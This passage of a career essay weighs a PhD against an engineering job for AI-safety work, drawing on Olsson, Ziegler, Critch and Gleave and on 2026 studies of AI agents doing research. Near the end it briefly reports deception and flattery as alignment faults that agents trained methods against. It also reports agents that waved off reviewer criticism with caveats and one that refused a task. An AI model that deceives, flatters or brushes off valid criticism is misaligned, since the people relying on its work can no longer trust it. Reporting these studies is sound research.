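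The six-week figure also doesn't count the skills Ziegler already had. Olsson's guide for 80,000 Hours assumes that readers have a technical degree or comparable experience, and enough skill to pass a software engineering interview at Google. She expected even those readers to need at least 200 hours of focused work to learn to implement and debug machine-learning algorithms. Six ordinary working weeks come to 240 hours, and in some weeks Ziegler and his housemate worked twelve hours a day. Someone with a full-time job and eight free hours a week would need about six months to reach 200 hours.

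Both speakers conceded much of this. Ziegler said his knowledge was "pretty shaky" after the six weeks and that he had skated past some of the basics in his interviews. He later wished he had spent a little more time on the fundamentals. He called himself privileged to have had a couple of months to try, and he expected most people to need longer. Olsson attributed much of her success to luck, because OpenAI would not have been hiring people like her if she had left graduate school in a different year.

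Wiblin also saw that two success stories are weak evidence of how often a strategy works. When he asked for failures, Ziegler mentioned a couple of good software engineers who had done trials with the safety team and found machine learning too painful to continue. One of them then went to work for MIRI, so even this failure was mild. Neither guest described anyone who had given up a job, studied for months and received no offers.

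Olsson nevertheless guessed that most software developers could move into a role like hers, and she thought one of the main barriers was a lack of time and flexibility. Ziegler was less sure and thought that few people had tried to do it as quickly as he had. Ryan Carey, a safety researcher who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours and had heard from many would-be engineers, considered the move often realistic for software engineers who wanted to work on safety, but thought the bar seemed high (Bye 2019, *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*). He and Olsson could both be right if most developers could learn the work but a team of six could hire only a few of them. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to the guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that they needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide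 implied.

### What a PhD is for

Neither guest was against doctorates. Olsson recommended a PhD to people who need to work extensively with a mentor who has very sharp research intuition. If a year of that would be enough, she suggested a residency or fellowship, such as Google's. Two months after the episode, she left engineering for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine 2019) quotes her as having greatly enjoyed interviewing applicants for the organisation's fellowship for PhD students in AI. Ziegler would consider returning to university if he had research questions of his own and thought it was the right place to pursue them. Both thought their jobs had prepared them, or could have prepared them, for a doctorate.

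Olsson thought a PhD goes much better with a clear goal, even if the goal later changes. She compared academia to a hackerspace, a shared workshop where people can make good use of the equipment if they have a project but otherwise just plug things together. She also thought students have to know how to motivate themselves when nobody sets them tasks. She advised against going straight from an undergraduate degree, where teachers provide most of the structure, to a PhD, which has very little.

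Critch sets a similar condition in *Deliberate Grad School*, that students be deliberate, but his student can pursue the important subject on the side, whereas Olsson wanted the research itself to have a purpose. She had plenty of the freedom Critch valued, but it didn't make up for working alone on something whose importance she doubted. Her advice is also more useful to readers who aren't sure they are self-driven. Critch addresses people who already are, while Olsson thinks people learn self-direction from experience and suggests practising on side projects, or in a job that leaves some time unstructured, before committing to a doctorate.

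Critch's name comes up about 85% of the way through the interview, as the guests discuss what to learn first. Olsson had just said that someone could do a PhD in theoretical computer science, unrelated to safety, and then move into safety work with a good feel for research. Ziegler pointed out that Christiano had done this. He added that it is hard to learn to do research and to work on AI safety at the same time, because safety had no well-developed paradigm to learn from.

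Olsson then cited a blog post by Critch on the harm of feeling pressed to be useful immediately. Her description matches *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, which is on the episode's reading list. She applied the point to her own career, saying that her technical work had not yet had much impact but was what she needed to do to have an impact later. Critch had been advising people to learn in graduate school, and Olsson found that his advice applied equally well to a job.

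Earlier in the interview, the guests had disagreed over another of Critch's points, without mentioning him. Wiblin asked whether it helps to have people who care about safety working on capabilities at a leading laboratory. Ziegler thought that having more such people in an organisation was better, even if they had no direct say in its decisions, though he considered direct work on safety significantly more valuable. Olsson replied that "simply standing nearby and caring" would make no particular difference, which is close to Critch's own wording. She thought people could have an influence if they became experts in how organisations come to make safe or unsafe decisions and then worked their way into a position of power.

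## How later writers answered, and what faster AI progress changes

The few later writers who respond to Critch by name mostly pass his advice on. Rohin Shah, whose 2021 FAQ opens with Critch's words about scarce mentors, had run into the same shortage. He had been giving at least ten minutes to everyone who emailed him questions, and wrote the answers down because he probably couldn't keep that up. The FAQ distinguishes research leads from research helpers, who carry out projects that leads propose. Leads typically have a PhD in AI or something similar, but a long record of research can take its place, and several leads have no doctorate. Helpers need less research experience. This describes who held the jobs in 2021, but it doesn't show that the degree made the leads good at them, since people admitted to top departments might have done well anywhere.

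In a forum thread, a doctoral student about to start a fourth year recommended *Deliberate Grad School* and "Leveraging Academia" to someone planning a PhD in Australia. The student also advised choosing a thesis committee of professors who are easy to get along with and open to long-term concerns. The person planning the PhD worried first about money, which Critch's essay barely discusses. The stipend would be a quarter of their salary, and they had children to feed.

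Critch's advice also circulates without his name. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a guide compiled mostly without attribution, closely follows his 2018 advice to learn before trying to contribute. But it also advises students to draft their own research agenda, different from their supervisor's, and to spend at least a day on the first version. This gives them early practice in choosing problems, which one of Critch's commenters thought was missing from "consume" mode. Another guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, copied its account of the types of alignment work almost entirely from Shah and took other passages from Olsson. Because of this copying, a newcomer who finds the same advice in four places may be hearing from only one or two people.

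### Gleave's case for the doctorate

Adam Gleave's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* takes up Critch's question without mentioning him. Gleave did a PhD at Berkeley and then founded FAR.AI, an alignment research nonprofit. He recommends a doctorate only to people who want to become research leads. He advises those who want to be very good at carrying out experiments to join a strong team as research engineers, because they will learn faster there than in a PhD.

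The main argument is that a mentor can give feedback much faster than experiments can. Testing an idea can easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor can often see at once that it is a dead end and explain why. A student who proposes an idea every week would hear about 250 such judgements in five years, while someone working alone would finish about ten tests. Mentors can be wrong, so their judgements are worth less than test results. Gleave therefore advises students to learn to predict the opinions of many good researchers, including other professors, postdocs and senior students, until they start to disagree with their own adviser for good reasons.

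Critch recommended watching productive researchers, but he saw free time as the main attraction of graduate school. Gleave also values the autonomy, and thinks three to five years of funding is enough to try two or more risky agendas. But Gleave thinks the people around a student matter enormously, and advises applicants to ask how good a researcher and mentor the supervisor is, how interested the supervisor is in AI safety, and how much choice of projects students get. Current students in the lab can answer some of these questions.

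The essay also compares the paths more fairly than Critch did. Gleave writes that the best option on one path usually beats the typical option on another, so people should explore several at once. A machine-learning engineer at a top safety nonprofit is probably better placed than a doctoral student in a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety.

Gleave concedes that a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work but does very little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety. This is a large concession, because Critch's researcher who studies tree roots for the sake of the climate may be excellent at getting results about roots without knowing whether they help the climate. Gleave suggests writing one- or two-page proposals and showing them to safety researchers, who can judge whether the work would reduce any risk, and to other AI researchers, who can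 judge whether it is feasible and technically interesting. Students would mostly have to find the safety researchers themselves, at workshops, internships or shared offices.

### Whether companies train researchers just as well

Gleave thinks engineers at companies seldom become research leads, because managers tend to set the questions and engineers get little practice choosing them. Several commenters on Gleave's essay disagreed. One offered to bet that industry laboratories would train many more alignment researchers than universities, and thought five years as a research engineer was at least as good for learning research as most PhDs. This commenter said that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates, who then get at least some mentoring. An OpenAI employee with no undergraduate degree said this matched their own experience. The employee had published papers before joining,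 then explored research directions with guidance from a manager and advice from colleagues, but warned others not to generalise from such an unusual case.

A commenter with friends at Google and DeepMind doubted that companies were a natural place to train researchers from scratch, and called academia the only system that could do it at scale in the next few years. But the commenter also worried that academics willing to supervise safety students were leaving for industry. If so, companies may be hiring away the mentors Gleave's argument depends on.

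The harshest criticism was that many PhDs teach bad methods, obscure writing and possessiveness about ideas, and that almost any job is better preparation than a bad adviser. Gleave agreed that students should refuse such advisers but defended the ordinary training. Doctoral students learn to compare a method with a baseline, repeat runs with different random starting points and report how uncertain the results are. Gleave often finds these steps missing from the work of safety researchers who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring. Gleave had also seen most students of flawed advisers turn out fine, though this might be due to the admissions process.

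A former doctoral student in cognitive psychology estimated that developing and evaluating research programmes took less than 1% of a student's working time, or at most about two and a half weeks over five years. This is a guess from another field, but it is worth asking current students how much time they spend this way, because a PhD spent entirely on carrying out an adviser's projects loses its advantage over an engineering job.

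*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, argues for working at companies instead. The author often dropped ideas for lack of computing power, and thinks academics have trouble finding out which problems are urgent at the leading companies. Supervisors may meet students only once a week and may not know their topic. The heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Yet the author considers developing research taste a good reason to do a PhD, since students can try ideas, watch them fail and try again. A mid-ranked programme is also often easier to get into than a safety organisation, the author adds. One reader went further and called a PhD the easiest research funding to get for anyone who doesn't already have a doctorate.

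Almost everyone in these exchanges agrees that a good mentor matters more than the kind of institution. They disagree about where good mentors are easier to find, and base their arguments on their own careers and those of people they know. Nobody compares similar people who took different paths, so Gleave's claim that the PhD has the better track record is an impression based on his experience.

### Universities in 2025 and 2026

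Supervisors who take alignment seriously have become easier to find since Critch offered to look for them. Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the Montreal professor David Krueger, who said most academics had considered the field "very fringe" until quite recently. By then, according to the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra, AI safety was a very hot topic among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, had grown about twentyfold in three years, and it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Mentors therefore remained scarce, and newcomers now had to get into a selective mentoring programme, whereas Critch had relied on Berkeley's admissions committees to choose them.

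One reader of Gleave's essay took the popularity of MATS among mentors as a sign that many researchers would gladly give a newcomer half an hour a week. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour every other week, which averages to the same half hour. But another reader pointed out that MATS mentorships are short. Research taste probably takes years to develop.

Researchers were leaving universities anyway. Transformer puts the average computer science stipend at about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff, and training a leading model takes more computing power than any department has. Many academics also believe they need a company's access to its models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do. Companies also have a drawback for someone learning to choose problems. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications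 and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, which discouraged researchers from starting some projects.

A physicist tried to combine academic and alignment research before leaving the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on the theory of alignment. The physicist spent much of 2024 on papers about neural networks that felt a little like alignment research and would still count as academic output. Academics didn't think much of the papers, and they were no use for alignment. Critch's 2018 email warns against this compromise. The papers did have some value as practice, because the physicist learned machine-learning theory from them that new colleagues lacked.

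### How many years are left

Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, so the path looks poor if AI transforms society within five years and much better if that takes ten. One commenter objected that "within ten years" doesn't mean "in about ten years", and that someone who expects such AI at any time in the next decade should start research as soon as possible. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD made someone's research three times as good, it could be enough for that research to be useful in half of those futures.

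An illustration with invented numbers shows what this disagreement turns on. Suppose an engineer prepares for half a year and then produces one unit of useful safety research a year. A doctoral student produces p units a year for 5.5 years, and k units a year after that. Research stops mattering after T years, perhaps because AI has taken over the work. If T is longer than 5.5, the two paths tie when

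T − 0.5 = 5.5p + k(T − 5.5)

If the student manages 0.3 units a year during the degree and T is ten years, the graduate has to be about 1.7 times as productive as the engineer to catch up. If T is seven years, the graduate has to be 3.2 times as productive. A threefold improvement, the commenter's example, makes up for the time spent on the degree only if T is longer than about seven years. But a student who produces 0.8 units a year during the PhD needs to be only about 1.1 times as productive afterwards when T is ten. Another of Gleave's readers argued, without the algebra, that a student who does safety research throughout a doctorate loses little time.

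Most of Critch's 2015 advice amounts to raising p, by choosing a flexible programme and using the free hours for work that matters. In his 2018 email, he is more willing to accept a low p in the early years in return for a higher k later.

Uncertainty about T can by itself favour the graduate. If T is equally likely to be four years or sixteen, the average is still ten, but with p at 0.3 the required k falls from 1.7 to about 1.5, because the graduate's advantage has longer to add up in the sixteen-year case. The objection about short timelines is stronger if a unit of research is worth more when AI arrives early, which may well be true, since fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. The example also treats k as fixed, although nobody has measured it and it surely varies more between advisers than between a typical PhD and a typical job.

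80,000 Hours has moved towards shorter preparation. Qureshi (2026) interviewed its cofounder Benjamin Todd in May 2026 about a new edition of its career advice, which considers scenarios from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Todd thinks not everyone has to plan for the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior official can do the most good at different times. But the practical steps take months: taking a short course, completing a project to show employers, and asking people at the organisations one hopes to join what to do in the next three months. Todd also cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who estimates a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. Someone who began a PhD in the autumn of 2026 would then be in their third year.

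### What AI agents can already do

AI agents now do much of what Ziegler spent six weeks learning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault for them. Most of the collaborators surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

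The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. A run of GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, on one of the questions failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions in five runs, two of which were pilots. The original authors also knew that an AI had written the papers they were reviewing, and they had already answered the questions their own way.

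Ziegler would recognise this division between implementation and judgement about what is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that judgement more directly by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another researcher would agree with them on an estimated 77%. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is hard to tell from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models at practical tasks. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither the researchers nor the models had the chance to form a considered opinion.

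The researchers' disagreements matter at least as much for anyone choosing a PhD. Baig and colleagues estimate that the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. The 77% comes from the pairs that remained after discussion and after filtering for strong confidence and large differences in score. If experienced safety researchers disagree this much on a first reading, a student who learns to predict one adviser's verdicts may be learning that adviser's preferences, which strengthens Gleave's advice to study several people's judgement.

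The gap between engineering and taste is also less clear than these two studies suggest. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated experiment design from coding by having a fixed agent write all the code. On the seven AI research problems it attempted (it refused an eighth), Claude Opus 5.5 reached a score comparable to the best human expert's with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, while the best final scores they could reach doubled about every fifteen months. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents devised better training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the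 agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help.

In both of these studies someone else had chosen the problem, and a score quickly showed whether an attempt had worked. Models do worse when they have to decide what is worth attempting. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies in political economy than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish in 2026, and found that models took up a field's topics and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches researchers chose. Matching what a field did next is an imperfect test of taste, since fields also follow fashions, but expert reviewers gave the lowest marks to the proposals that resembled no human paper.

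These results weaken the 2018 case for the engineering route more than they weaken the case for learning to do research. Agents can do much of the engineering that OpenAI hired Ziegler to do, and they are also good at choosing experiments when a problem has a clear score. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which scores are worth improving and why. An engineer who supervises agents may get more practice at these decisions than Ziegler did, if the employer allows it.

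Students can use the same agents. If an experiment that once took six months now takes two weeks, students can see many more of their ideas fail during a PhD, and they need less programming skill. In the illustration, agents could therefore raise p. But a week of agent work at the budget Kirgis and colleagues allowed would cost more than many students' monthly stipends.

It is much harder to predict how agents will change k. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 because models have poor research taste is betting that this weakness will last into the 2030s, but the evidence comes from models that may be replaced within months. The bet can be smaller if the student plans to reconsider the degree later. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes a first-hand example of a student who decided before enrolling to reassess the degree later, and left when the time came. Someone doing the same now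 could check each year whether they still choose problems better than the models they use.
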